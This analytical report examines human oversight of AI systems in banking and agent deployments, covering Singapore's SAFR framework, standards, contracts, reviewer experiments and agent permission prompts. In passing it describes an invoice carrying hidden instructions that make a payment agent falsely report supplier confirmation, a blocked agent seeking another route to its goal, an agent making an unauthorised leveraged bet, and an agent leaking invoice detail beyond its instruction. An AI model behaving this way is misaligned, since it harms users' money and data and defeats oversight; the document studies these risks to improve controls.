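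Only "escalate" puts a person in the loop. "Observe" lets somebody review the payment, but the money may be gone by then. Charltons Quantum's *MAS and Industry Publish SAFR White Paper* therefore describes SAFR as moving control from human sign-off to rules a machine can check. People still write the rules but no longer approve most payments.

This should reduce approval fatigue, since a clerk who sees 20 unusual payments a day can check each one more carefully than a clerk who sees 1,000. But it also limits how many errors she can catch. Suppose 10 of those 1,000 payments are wrong, and the engine escalates six of the 10. If the clerk catches five of these six, her detection rate is 83%, but the bank has stopped only half of the wrong payments. Training her better could catch at most one more, so the bank would gain more from improving the rules.

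### What the clerk sees and what the log records

Boksic reports that SAFR's drafters criticise how institutions escalate decisions today, often through "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag" with no deadline or audit record. SAFR instead gives the reviewer the envelope, which puts the proposed action and the evidence in one place.

The log must contain the envelope as the agent submitted it, the mandate that limited the agent, the rules the engine applied, the outcome and its basis, and the time each stage took. The times could be very useful to an inspector. If a clerk's review counts as a stage, the log would show whether she spent four minutes or one second on a payment, much like Cigna's internal timing records. But no field shows whether she phoned the supplier or just read the envelope.

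That difference matters because the envelope may be false, a problem that Boksic notes the SAFR paper acknowledges. An attacker could hide instructions in an invoice that make the agent report, consistently but wrongly, that the supplier has confirmed its new account. A clerk who read the envelope carefully and relied on it would approve the payment. Boksic proposes comparing the envelope with an independent record of what the agent did, which is also what Treblle sells. The argument is still sound, because the agent should not be the only source of evidence about its own conduct.

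The agent must also be unable to change the payment after the clerk approves it. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* describes finance chiefs who tie each approval to the exact amount, recipient and account, and keep the approval step outside the AI system. If the agent then changes the account number, the approval no longer applies.

How a bank installs SAFR may affect how easily an agent can avoid it. According to Fintech News Singapore, the bank can have the agent produce a governance record before each action, or use a gateway that intercepts the requests an existing agent sends to other systems. The gateway looks safer if an agent fails to report an action, as long as every request must pass through the gateway.

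### The framework's legal status

Singapore's banks do not have to follow SAFR. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) points out that the SAFR paper is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect, and does not anticipate future guidance. The firm calls SAFR a "runtime standard", but only in the sense of a technical specification.

MAS is preparing separate guidelines on AI risk management, which will carry more weight. In a press release of 20 March 2026, reproduced by Mondo Visione, MAS called them "proposed". PYMNTS reports that on 5 August MAS told Singapore's parliament it was still finalising the guidelines, which cover AI agents. They will set out principles instead of fixed technical rules, so even the final version may not specify for a bank which payments a person must approve.

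SAFR could fill that gap informally. An inspector who thinks a bank controls its agents poorly could ask why the bank did not use a method that MAS helped design. Charltons Quantum expects this because MAS's earlier voluntary work on AI, starting with its 2018 principles on fairness and accountability, now shapes its conversations with the firms it supervises. The prediction is plausible, but such questions would put much less pressure on a bank than a rule with a penalty.

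SAFR supplies some of what an enforceable rule needs. It gives banks a way to define what triggers human review, makes the institution responsible for the controls, and specifies what counts as good evidence. But none of its four parts tests how well the clerk reviews a payment, and it has no sanction of its own.

There is also little evidence yet of how well it works. Fintech News Singapore lists examples from Mastercard, Ant International, Visa, Circle, Manulife, and OCBC with Bank of Singapore. Rajah & Tann Asia's summary of the case studies describes tasks such as routine payments and document review, but gives no figures for errors the checkpoint stopped or missed.

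Financial companies are building similar controls of their own. In May 2026 the American financial technology company Fiserv launched agentOS, a system for running banks' agents that includes human approval, kill switches and audit trails. Six banks helped to build it, but PYMNTS reported in August that only two institutions were running it, in a trial version. JPMorgan Chase, which helped to develop SAFR, told the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that it is developing controls for more advanced agents, including human override and "escalation boundaries for higher-risk actions". If other firms follow their example, financial companies will commonly require human approval for a minority of risky actions and use software to check the rest.

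Regulators elsewhere have been less specific. Nikhil Rathi, head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, said in June that legislation "will never keep up" with AI and that traditional rule-making would no longer work in some areas. The EU's financial supervisors have called for "enhanced governance" of frontier AI models in finance, but according to PYMNTS their statement is general and includes no operational framework.

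### What ISO standards can prove

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, have drafted guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, that is not limited to finance. It reached the public comment stage in November 2025, and a draft at this stage can still change before publication. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42105* (2025) gives 24 November as the publication date of the British draft, and DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42105* (2025) records that German comments closed on 16 February 2026.

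Even after publication, ISO/IEC 42105 will be guidance, so it will give auditors recommendations but no list of requirements that a company must meet. A bank that claims to follow it may have adopted all of its recommendations or only the convenient ones. A customer could still use a contract to make particular recommendations compulsory for a supplier.

ISO/IEC 42001 does contain requirements, but they cover an organisation's management of AI in general. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001* (2025) describes it as a standard for setting up, running and continually improving an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures a company uses to control its AI. It applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI. A company can hire an outside certification body to audit and certify its system.

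At the bank's loan desk, such an audit could show that a written policy assigns trained officers to review refusals, that managers check whether staff follow it, and that the bank acts on the problems it finds. It would not show that the officers catch wrong refusals. One certified bank might catch 80% of them and another 20%, and both could keep their certificates if they followed their procedures and worked on their weaknesses.

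Certification is more informative if the bank has committed to a measurable result. If its policy sets a minimum detection rate, an auditor can ask to see the measurements and what the bank did when it missed the target. But the organisation largely chooses what to measure, and a bank that expects poor results has a reason to measure training hours instead. The certificate may cover only part of the company's AI work, so a customer should check its scope.

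ISO/IEC 42001 also became a European standard in 2026, as shown by the Slovenian edition listed in iTeh Standards' *SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001* (2026). This status alone does not give companies a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

### Who checks the auditors and the agents

A certificate's reliability depends on the body that issues it. ISO/IEC 42006, a separate standard from 2025, sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, according to AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*. This should make it harder for a company to find an unqualified auditor who will approve anything, though the company still chooses and pays the auditor.

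California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol on a public state register before carrying out certain audits, and would let people report misconduct by enrolled auditors. A customer could then check an auditor's record before relying on its report. But the register would not oblige a company to have its reviewers tested, and an enrolled auditor could still examine only the bank's paperwork.

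Certifying the agent itself would be closer to what a customer wants to know. In 2025 the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched AIUC-1, a standard that combines audits and certification of AI agents with insurance. An auditor can test whether the agent stops and asks for approval when it should, but not how carefully the customer's clerk will read the request, because that depends on the clerk's workload and training.

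Payment companies are working on the narrower problem of identifying agents. Electronic Payments International reports that Ant International, Mastercard and Visa plan shared "Know-Your-Agent" principles for registering and identifying agents across their networks. Each company would keep its own checks and make its own decisions. Payment networks have a strong means of enforcement because they can refuse transactions from unidentified agents. In principle, they could also refuse transactions that lack proof of human approval. However, the current plan is about identity, and a correctly identified agent can still pay the wrong supplier.

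NIST, the US standards agency, began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Its early work covers security, how organisations should identify agents, and how they should control what agents are authorised to do. This is useful groundwork, since an approval means little if nobody can tell which agent requested it. But a separate standard is needed for when a person must approve an action and how well they must review it.

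### Contracts and the right to inspect

A contract can make any of these documents binding on the companies that sign it. It can also create a duty of human review that isn't in any standard. For example, a court let patients sue UnitedHealth over a promise that clinical staff and physicians would decide their claims.

A breach is easier to prove if the contract includes a right to inspect. Under DORA, the EU's digital resilience law for finance, contracts with technology suppliers that support critical or important functions must give the financial firm and its supervisor rights of access, inspection and audit. DORA does not require human review, but a bank that has outsourced an important process could use these rights to check whether the supplier's staff reviewed the AI's outputs as promised.

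Suppose the bank outsources its first review of loan applications. A clause that promises "appropriate human oversight" would give it very little to enforce. A better clause would name the decisions that need approval, limit the number of files per reviewer, require the supplier to log what each reviewer opened, and let the bank inspect those logs and test the reviewers. It would also state what the supplier owes if it breaches these terms. A large bank may be able to negotiate such a clause, but a small company that buys a standard product from a large vendor usually has to accept the vendor's contract.

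Contracts also determine who pays for an agent's mistakes. In Fortune, Lichtenberg (2026) gives the example of a customer who asks an agent to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars and loses the money because the agent misreads the instruction and makes an unauthorised leveraged bet. He writes that nobody currently has to repay the customer. That is probably too sweeping, since liability depends on the contract and the applicable law, but many customers may have no clear claim. Researchers from Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two smaller companies have proposed a financial protection framework for such losses. Such compensation could reduce the demand for human approval, because a customer sure of repayment has less reason to pay somebody to check each transaction.

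### Insurers' conditions

An insurer could enforce human review by making it a condition of cover. For example, a policy might pay for an AI agent's mistaken transfers only if a person had approved every transfer above S$20,000. The company would then have a financial reason to keep its approval logs, because without them it might lose its claim. But if the insurer looks at the logs only after a loss, careless reviewing can go unnoticed for years.

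Insurers can also respond to AI risks by refusing to cover them. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, notes that insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An exclusion gives a company a reason to be careful, since it bears the loss itself, but the insurer no longer has a reason to check the company's reviewers. Bauer also cites a companion paper in which customers learn nothing about a provider's quality from its insurance if the insurer does not monitor the provider, however large the cover is.

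### A formal model of penalties for failed oversight

Bauer asks how large a penalty a contract would need before customers could trust a promise of human oversight, and whether courts would enforce it. He argues that until the AI Act's high-risk duties apply in late 2027, contracts are the only way to settle whether human backup is real. He overlooks Article 22 of the GDPR, under which the Amsterdam appeal court examined that question, but his argument is fair for expert services sold between businesses.

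Suppose a client pays for AI-drafted tax advice that the provider's experts are supposed to check, and a serious error would cost the client €100,000. The client cannot see whether the experts are able to catch such an error. The provider could signal that they are by promising to pay a fixed sum if the advice fails, which would be too expensive a promise for a provider whose experts approve everything. In Bauer's model, the promise works only if it meets three conditions:

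- It is large enough to compensate the client on average, including for failures the client cannot prove.
- The provider has enough capital or insurance to pay it.
- A court will enforce it.

If the client can prove only half of all failures, the sum must be at least twice the loss, or €200,000. Bauer writes the minimum multiple as 1 / [θ(1 − ξκ)], where θ is the basic chance of proving a failure, ξ measures how far the checker and the system that did the work depend on the same AI model, and κ is the share of errors that AI systems have in common. If θ is 0.5 and ξκ is 0.2, the multiple rises from 2 to 2.5, and the sum to €250,000. Reliance on the same model makes a promise of oversight more expensive because the checker tends to miss the same errors as the system it checks.

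Courts may refuse to enforce a payment so far above the actual loss. In English law since the 2015 *Cavendish* and *ParkingEye* judgment, a payment for breach is an unlawful penalty only if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the innocent party. That interest can go beyond compensation. In *ParkingEye*, it was running a parking scheme. Bauer suggests that a court could also recognise an interest in keeping capable people behind an AI system.

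This makes the model circular. Clients will pay for proven human backup only if they expect courts to enforce large promises, and courts will see an interest worth protecting only if clients can buy such backup. Bauer expresses this as m = 1 + λF(m), leaving aside limits on the provider's capital. Here m is the multiple of the actual loss that people expect courts to enforce, λ is the most that courts would add to the actual loss, and F(m) is the share of cases in which a promise of that size works. If everyone expects courts to award only the actual loss, m is 1, no promise works, and the expectation proves correct. If λ is large enough, there is a second stable outcome in which courts enforce much larger sums.

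In Bauer's calibration for England, expectations above 1.77 times the loss move towards the higher outcome, and those below it fall back to plain compensation. He puts the historical English multiple near four. He finds that only plain compensation is stable in the United States and Austria, so the €200,000 promise would not work there.

In the model, the higher outcome disappears if insurers withdraw and providers can no longer cover 1.77 times the loss. If insurers stay away long enough for expectations to fall below the tipping point, restoring cover does not bring the higher outcome back. In one simulation, the multiple was still 1.00 thirty periods after cover returned, while an exclusion that lasted a single period did no permanent harm.

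These results depend on strong assumptions. Courts in the model look at the state of the market, then either recognise the interest and enforce the whole sum or reject it and award only the actual loss. Real judges usually start from the clause and the precedents. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised such an interest. He calibrated the main figures from legal sources and his own earlier work instead of estimating them from data. Software has checked part of the mathematics, but this doesn't test the legal assumptions. Bauer discloses that he runs a compliance consultancy and sells a book based on this research.

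The parties may be able to avoid the problem by drafting the contract differently. English penalty law applies to payments for breach, not to the price itself. The client could therefore agree to pay €10,000 a month for advice with documented expert review and €6,000 for any month without it. Bauer accepts that when parties can use substitutes like this, the only harm from strict courts is the cost of drafting the substitute. The client would still need the right to inspect the provider's review records to know which price to pay.

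## Experiments on people reviewing AI recommendations

Human review improves an AI system's decisions only if reviewers correct more mistakes than they introduce. Research on whether they do is mixed. Radiologists who disagreed with an AI tool about blood clots were usually right, but recruiters and bankers in a European Commission experiment followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one.

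### How review can add errors

Let d be a reviewer's detection rate and f her false-alarm rate, which is the share of the AI's correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. If e is the AI's own error rate on a yes/no decision, and her overrides are final, the error rate after review is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first part is the AI's mistakes that she misses, and the second is the correct outputs that she spoils.

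Suppose the bank's system makes 1,000 loan recommendations and 2% of them are wrong. With a detection rate of 40%, the loan officer corrects 8 of the 20 wrong recommendations and misses 12. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, she also overturns 49 of the 980 correct ones. The bank ends up with 61 wrong decisions, so her review has raised the error rate from 2% to 6.1%. Her 57 overrides make her look conscientious, although only 8 of them were right.

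Review reduces errors only if f is below ed / (1 − e), which means that more than half of the overrides must be right. With an AI error rate of 2% and a detection rate of 40%, the limit is about 0.8%, so review helps only if the officer overturns fewer than 8 of the 980 correct recommendations. If the AI were wrong 20% of the time, the limit would be 10%, and the same officer would reduce errors. When a company upgrades to a more accurate AI, a reviewer who used to reduce errors can therefore start adding them, even if she works exactly as before.

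The formula treats all errors as equally bad. If the officer reviews only refusals, her correct overrides spare applicants a wrongful refusal, but her false alarms lead to bad loans. Someone who thinks a wrongful refusal is ten times worse than a bad loan would accept a false-alarm rate of up to about 8%. The bank, which loses money on bad loans, may want a much lower rate. It could also send each override to a second officer, who would correct some of the false alarms.

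Telling officers to be more suspicious tends to increase both the errors they catch and their false alarms, because they reject more correct recommendations as well as more incorrect ones. Psychologists know this trade-off from signal detection theory, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker applied to human oversight in 2024. To catch more errors without more false alarms, officers need better information or more skill.

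### Recruiters and bankers with a discriminatory AI

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023 for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as both job and loan applicants. As job applicants, they added up numbers for five minutes, and as loan applicants, they decided how much of a loan to repay. The team then trained AI models to predict who would perform well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

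Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, alone, with the fair AI or with the generic AI. The researchers paid the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The screen showed the grade the AI gave each characteristic, and the researchers warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, the professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Those who worked without AI favoured women. Those who used the fair AI showed no such preference, and those who used the generic AI discriminated against women. The fair AI did not reduce bias based on nationality.

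The professionals also ignored a lot of useful advice. Even when the AI's overall grades for two applicants differed by two points, they chose the one with the better grade only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time, and those who had an AI earned no more than those without one. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an AI's advice, and say they did not find automation bias. These reviewers overrode the AI often but not selectively, a problem that a company checking only for rubber-stamping would have missed.

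The experiment left out much of what a real recruiter could contribute. The professionals saw only the characteristics that the generic model used, so they had no independent information to catch its mistakes with. In follow-up sessions, 13 of them said people are better at judging a candidate's particular situation, but the experiment gave them no chance to do this. They also wanted feedback on whether decisions had been correct, and guidance on when to override. More information might not have been enough, though, because the participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

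The experiment does not produce a detection rate, because discrimination is a pattern across many choices rather than an error in any one of them. EU Policy Lab (2025), a team within the Commission, concluded from it that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That conclusion is fair for reviewers who, like those in the experiment, see little beyond the information the model used, and many real reviewers are in that position.

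### When reviewers know less than the AI

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen gave people pretrial case files with or without a risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them. In a 2020 study, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

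A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled many experiments of this kind. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the person alone did better than the AI, and to worsen results when the AI alone did better. Gaube and colleagues use "synergy" for a combination that outperforms both the person and the AI alone, and treat it as the most demanding form of effective oversight.

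Later experiments fit this pattern. Lie detection is a good test because untrained people do no better than chance at it. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), Loconte, Monaro and colleagues gave 373 members of the public ten written statements each, about events such as car accidents and missed deadlines. A fictitious AI judged whether each statement was true, and it was right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other.

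People followed the accurate AI more than the inaccurate one. But the more confident the AI was, the more they deviated from it, especially when it predicted that somebody was lying. Their changes either made the AI's results worse or had no effect. This was partly because participants overestimated their ability to spot lies. The researchers suggest that people are also reluctant to accuse someone of lying. In an earlier experiment they cite (Kleinberg and Verschuere, 2021), a model alone was right 69% of the time, but accuracy fell to chance when people could adjust or overrule it.

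Suppose a reviewer has no skill and overrides a random share q of the AI's outputs. Her detection rate and false-alarm rate are then both q, so the formula gives an error rate after review of e + q(1 − 2e). If the AI is wrong 11% of the time and she overrides 10% of its outputs, the error rate rises to 18.8%. Random overrides raise the error rate of any AI that is right more than half the time, so a company cannot make up for unskilled reviewers by setting them a quota of overrides.

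Loconte and colleagues tested online recruits, not trained investigators, although they note that expertise such as police work does not significantly improve lie detection. They excluded 120 people, mostly for failing attention checks, which left fewer than the 454 participants they had calculated they needed.

Reviewers may also fail to notice which answers need correcting. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 items on which an AI model had low confidence and showed participants the model's two candidate answers. Seeing these answers raised participants' accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the 5.3-point gain was not statistically significant. About 77% of participants adopted the AI's suggestion when the model was right, and 61% did so when it was wrong.

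If rejecting a suggestion counts as an override, these reviewers overrode 39% of the AI's wrong suggestions and 23% of its correct ones. On a yes/no decision, overriding at those rates would reduce errors only if the AI was wrong more than 37% of the time. That might be true of a model's least confident answers, but few companies would buy a product that was wrong so often overall. The task was also harder than a yes/no decision, because participants who rejected a wrong suggestion still had to find the right answer, and they did so only 28.9% of the time.

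It is hard to know how far such results apply at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that much of the research consists of controlled studies that use mostly artificial tasks and proxy measures of oversight. Hospital records are more realistic, but cause and effect are harder to establish from them.

### Radiologists who disagreed with an AI tool

The most encouraging evidence comes from Northwell Health, an American hospital group whose researchers reviewed 32,501 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs (Iversen, 2026, *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*). A radiologist and an AI tool made by Aidoc both read each scan, and they agreed in 97.8% of cases. Chest radiology specialists then examined every disagreement and found that the original radiologist had been right in 88.7% of them.

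The radiologists disagreed with the AI on about 715 scans. If the hospitals had relied on the AI alone, about 634 of these results would have been wrong, or 2% of all scans. With the radiologists' decision final, about 81 were wrong, or 0.25%. The AI's error rate was about the same as in the loan example, but the radiologists overturned only about one in 400 of its correct results, while the loan officer overturned one in 20.

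An error rate of 2% also understates how often the tool missed clots. Most of these scans showed no clot, so the tool could miss many and still agree with the radiologists almost every time. It missed 15% of the confirmed clots. The specialists agreed with the radiologist in 89.8% of cases where the radiologist found a clot that the AI had missed, and in 85.6% of cases where the AI flagged a clot and the radiologist saw none.

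The specialists examined only the disagreements, so they would not have found a clot that both the AI and the radiologist missed. The radiologists' true detection rate is therefore unknown. The study also did not compare these radiologists with others who worked without the tool, so it cannot show whether the AI improved or worsened their own reading.

The share of correct overrides is also uncertain. AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* reported on an earlier conference presentation of the study, in which the AI was right in 23% of disagreements, about twice the published figure. The researchers therefore recommended a quality oversight process. But even on the earlier figure, more than three-quarters of the overrides were right, and review reduces errors if more than half are.

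The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* cites this study to argue for investing in experienced reviewers, and gives the example of a bank manager who answers for a lending model's decisions. That example differs from the study because the radiologists could examine the scan and make their own diagnosis, whereas a manager who sees only a score and a short explanation has much less information.

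### Why override rates are hard to interpret

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examined 117,063 scans for blood clots, read by 389 radiologists at a large academic health system that began introducing an AI tool in 2019. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged in the first year, but only 12% by the second.

This could mean that the radiologists had learned when to trust the AI, or that they had gradually stopped questioning it. The researchers say the data fit both explanations. Each radiologist's monthly number of these scans nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4, while patient mortality stayed roughly the same. That is reassuring, but most patients' survival does not depend on whether a radiologist accepts an AI alert, so the quality of review could have declined moderately without a noticeable change in mortality.

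Radiologists also differed widely in how often they accepted the AI's flags. Even after five years, some rejected half of them and others accepted nearly all. Unless their patients were very different, the two groups can't both have been using the tool well.

The team recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over an AI alert. The radiologists who did this least, for about 8% of alerts, and those who did it most, for about 45%, both agreed with the AI's flags 81% of the time. Those in between agreed 91% of the time. The researchers suggest that the radiologists who rarely looked at the alerts were bypassing the AI, while those who looked often were checking it closely. Both groups had an override rate of 19%, so an inspector who saw only that rate could not tell them apart.

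Follow-up scans did not settle whether the radiologist or the AI had been right. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI did not flag and the patient returned within 30 days, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot in 54% of the new scans. The radiologist may have been mistaken the first time, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. Only 3.8% of patients had a follow-up scan.

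### Ben Green's critique

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies require. He argues that requiring it can make matters worse, because the belief that somebody is checking makes it easier for a government to adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm without fixing it. When the algorithm causes harm, the vendor and the agency can blame the frontline worker who was supposed to catch the mistake.

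That worker often had little chance of catching it. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review.

Green wrote about governments, but companies have an additional reason to appoint weak reviewers, because human involvement can exempt them from duties under the GDPR and California's privacy regulations. The bank may still be exempt if the loan officer reads every file but misses 60% of the errors. Her name is on the refusals, even though she didn't choose the system or her workload.

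Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Private companies don't answer to voters, but a regulator or a large customer could demand the same evidence from them.

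Green's claim about what people can do is too sweeping. He himself notes that staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who used an algorithm to screen reports of child abuse and neglect, overrode many of its errors. The Northwell radiologists also did well. But these examples don't refute his argument about false reassurance. A company can cite the radiologists' success when it buys a hiring tool, even if its own recruiters work under conditions much closer to those in the Commission's experiment.

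### Conditions under which review works

The Northwell radiologists were trained for the task and could examine the evidence themselves. The participants in the lie-detection experiment had no relevant skill, and the recruiters and bankers had skill but no extra evidence. This comparison suggests that reviewers need both skill and evidence they can examine themselves, but it can't show which matters more, because the studies differed in many other ways.

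Expertise alone does not seem to protect reviewers from AI errors, since a wrong answer from an AI misled dermatologists too. Advice may also change experts' habits only briefly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study by Stevenson, which found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits.

Independent information may be more important. A reviewer who has only the model's data must analyse it better than the model did to catch its errors, which is difficult if the model is good. If the loan officer also has a payslip that the system lacked, she only has to notice that it doesn't match the system's income figure. This would help with factual errors more than with discrimination, because a recruiter who shares the AI's bias towards men will not see it as a mistake.

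There is less evidence on how much time reviewers need. They need enough to read the file, and Cigna's reported average of 1.2 seconds per claim was too short. But neither the Commission's experiment nor the lie-detection study tested different time limits, so they offer no basis for a rule such as five minutes per file. More time would also have done little to help people in the lie-detection study who could not recognise a lie.

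Feedback could help reviewers learn which of their overrides were right. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training reviewers on cases that include known AI errors and ensuring that overrides do not harm their careers when managers measure throughput. It also recommends showing reviewers the AI's confidence when they make each decision. Showing confidence needs testing in each setting, because people in the lie-detection experiment deviated more from the AI when it was more confident.

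Feedback also requires someone to find out what the right decision was. At Northwell, specialists could re-examine the scan and decide who had been right. A bank can see whether the applicants it accepted repaid their loans, but it usually doesn't learn whether those it refused would have. Hiring is harder still, because reviewers may have no agreed answer to check against. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that a reviewer who protects candidates from discrimination has to consider EU non-discrimination law, which has relied less on statistics than on context and judges' intuition. Two careful reviewers could disagree about the same candidate, and nobody could establish which of them was right.

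## Human approval of AI agents' actions: company practice and experiments

An AI agent may ask its user for permission dozens of times in an afternoon. The user must judge each small action, often without seeing how the actions fit together. Companies disagree about whether people can do this reliably, and Amazon has supported both positions.

### Amazon's two positions

In March 2026 Amazon was reported to require a senior engineer's sign-off on every AI-assisted code change by junior and mid-level engineers. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* cites an internal email obtained by the Financial Times. Amazon's engineers already reviewed one another's code, but the separate approval step for AI-assisted code was new. The rule followed a series of outages. An internal briefing linked a "trend of incidents" to AI-assisted changes and listed new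 uses of AI that still lacked established safeguards among the causes.

Amazon denies that AI-written code was at fault. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, the company said only one incident involved AI tools directly. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Even by Amazon's account, a person decided whether to act on the AI's advice and didn't catch the mistake.

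In June, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, said that human-in-the-loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard" in an interview for The Register's *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*. His main reason is that people stop paying attention. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports his comparison with an emergency room nurse, who responds to every alarm on her first day but becomes less disciplined after weeks of false alarms and eventually misses a real emergency. Brandwine expects people who repeatedly approve agents' actions to start well but soon do a poor job.

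The two positions are compatible because a senior engineer who signs off a code change judges finished work, while the people Brandwine describes approve one action after another. But his objection could also apply to the sign-off rule if AI helps junior engineers produce changes faster than senior engineers can read them.

Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the log distinguishes an agent's actions on a person's behalf from the person's own. Whoever deployed the agent is responsible if it causes an outage. Amazon also bans destructive actions, caps each agent's privileges and generates narrower permissions for each task. The Next Web notes that none of this is foolproof, since a blocked agent may look for another way to reach the same goal.

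This arrangement makes it clear who is accountable for an outage, but that doesn't prevent one. It could also create the illusion of control that Gaube and colleagues warn about, because an employee would be accountable for actions she never saw.

### Who agrees with Amazon, and who doesn't

The Next Web reports that Google, Microsoft and IBM agree with Amazon, but they made different points. Francis deSouza, the chief operating officer of Google Cloud, said of cyber defence that the industry had moved to AI-led work that people oversee. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued for turning a company's workflows and accumulated judgment into AI systems that improve with use, instead of adding a human checkpoint at every step. IBM called for human accountability at all stages of AI development and warned that a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering". Only Brandwine's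 argument, as reported, depends mainly on reviewers' declining attention.

All four companies sell AI agents or services for running them, and customers can use more of both if fewer actions have to wait for a person. Vendors can also profit from promoting human oversight. In Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025), Fay Kallel of Intuit Mailchimp, which sells marketing software, said that keeping people in the loop ensures that AI decisions match human judgment, ethics and goals. That claim reassures nervous buyers, but it assumes that the review works.

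Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) present the most developed opposing view in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, though they accept much of Brandwine's diagnosis. They argue that overseeing current agents gives users approval fatigue and gradually erodes the skills they need to spot mistakes. The person who approves an action is also usually the person who wants the task finished. They conclude that developers should redesign agents around the overseer's needs, for instance by adding deliberate pauses at important points and helping users regain their understanding of what the agent is doing. They also want employers to rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and help them keep their skills.

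Two of these three researchers work at Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models and tools, so they too work in the industry. Their position paper draws on earlier research and does not test whether the proposed remedies work.

### What an approval prompt shows

A language model cannot run a command or delete a file by itself. It needs a surrounding program, called a harness, to carry out its actions. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, describe how the two work together in coding agents:

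1. The model proposes an action, such as running a command.
2. The harness checks the action against its rules, which may allow it, block it or require the user's approval.
3. If the rules require approval, the harness pauses and shows the user a prompt.
4. If the user approves, the harness carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next one.

A single session can go through this cycle hundreds of times.

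The prompt typically shows the command but not its effects. A short, routine-looking command may start a long script, and the user can't tell from the prompt which files it will read, change or delete. Zhong and colleagues call this an information gap, and it affects even careful users.

The prompt may also leave out relevant earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. The agent instead copies individual invoice lines into a report, then asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so a user who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

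Companies can reduce the number of prompts in several ways, and often combine them:

| Method | What decides first | When a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | Nothing | Every time |
| Rules set in advance | A list of what to allow, ask about or block | When the rule is "ask" |
| Automatic classifier | A second AI model that judges each action | When the classifier refers the action, or after repeated blocks |
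| Review of exceptions | Rules or a model that pick out unusual or risky actions | Only for those actions |
| Staged changes | The agent works freely, but its changes are provisional | Before the changes become final |

Singapore's framework for financial agents, for example, combines rules with review of exceptions.

### How people answer prompts at work

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Like override rates, these figures don't show how well people review, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

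Other data from the company suggest more clearly that people want to avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. About half of active command-line users have written standing permissions for commands, and nearly all of those permissions are broad enough to let almost anything run.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they handle AI agents' requests for permission. They interviewed 18 people and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee described generating code under a three-hour deadline without reading any of it, then testing whether it worked.

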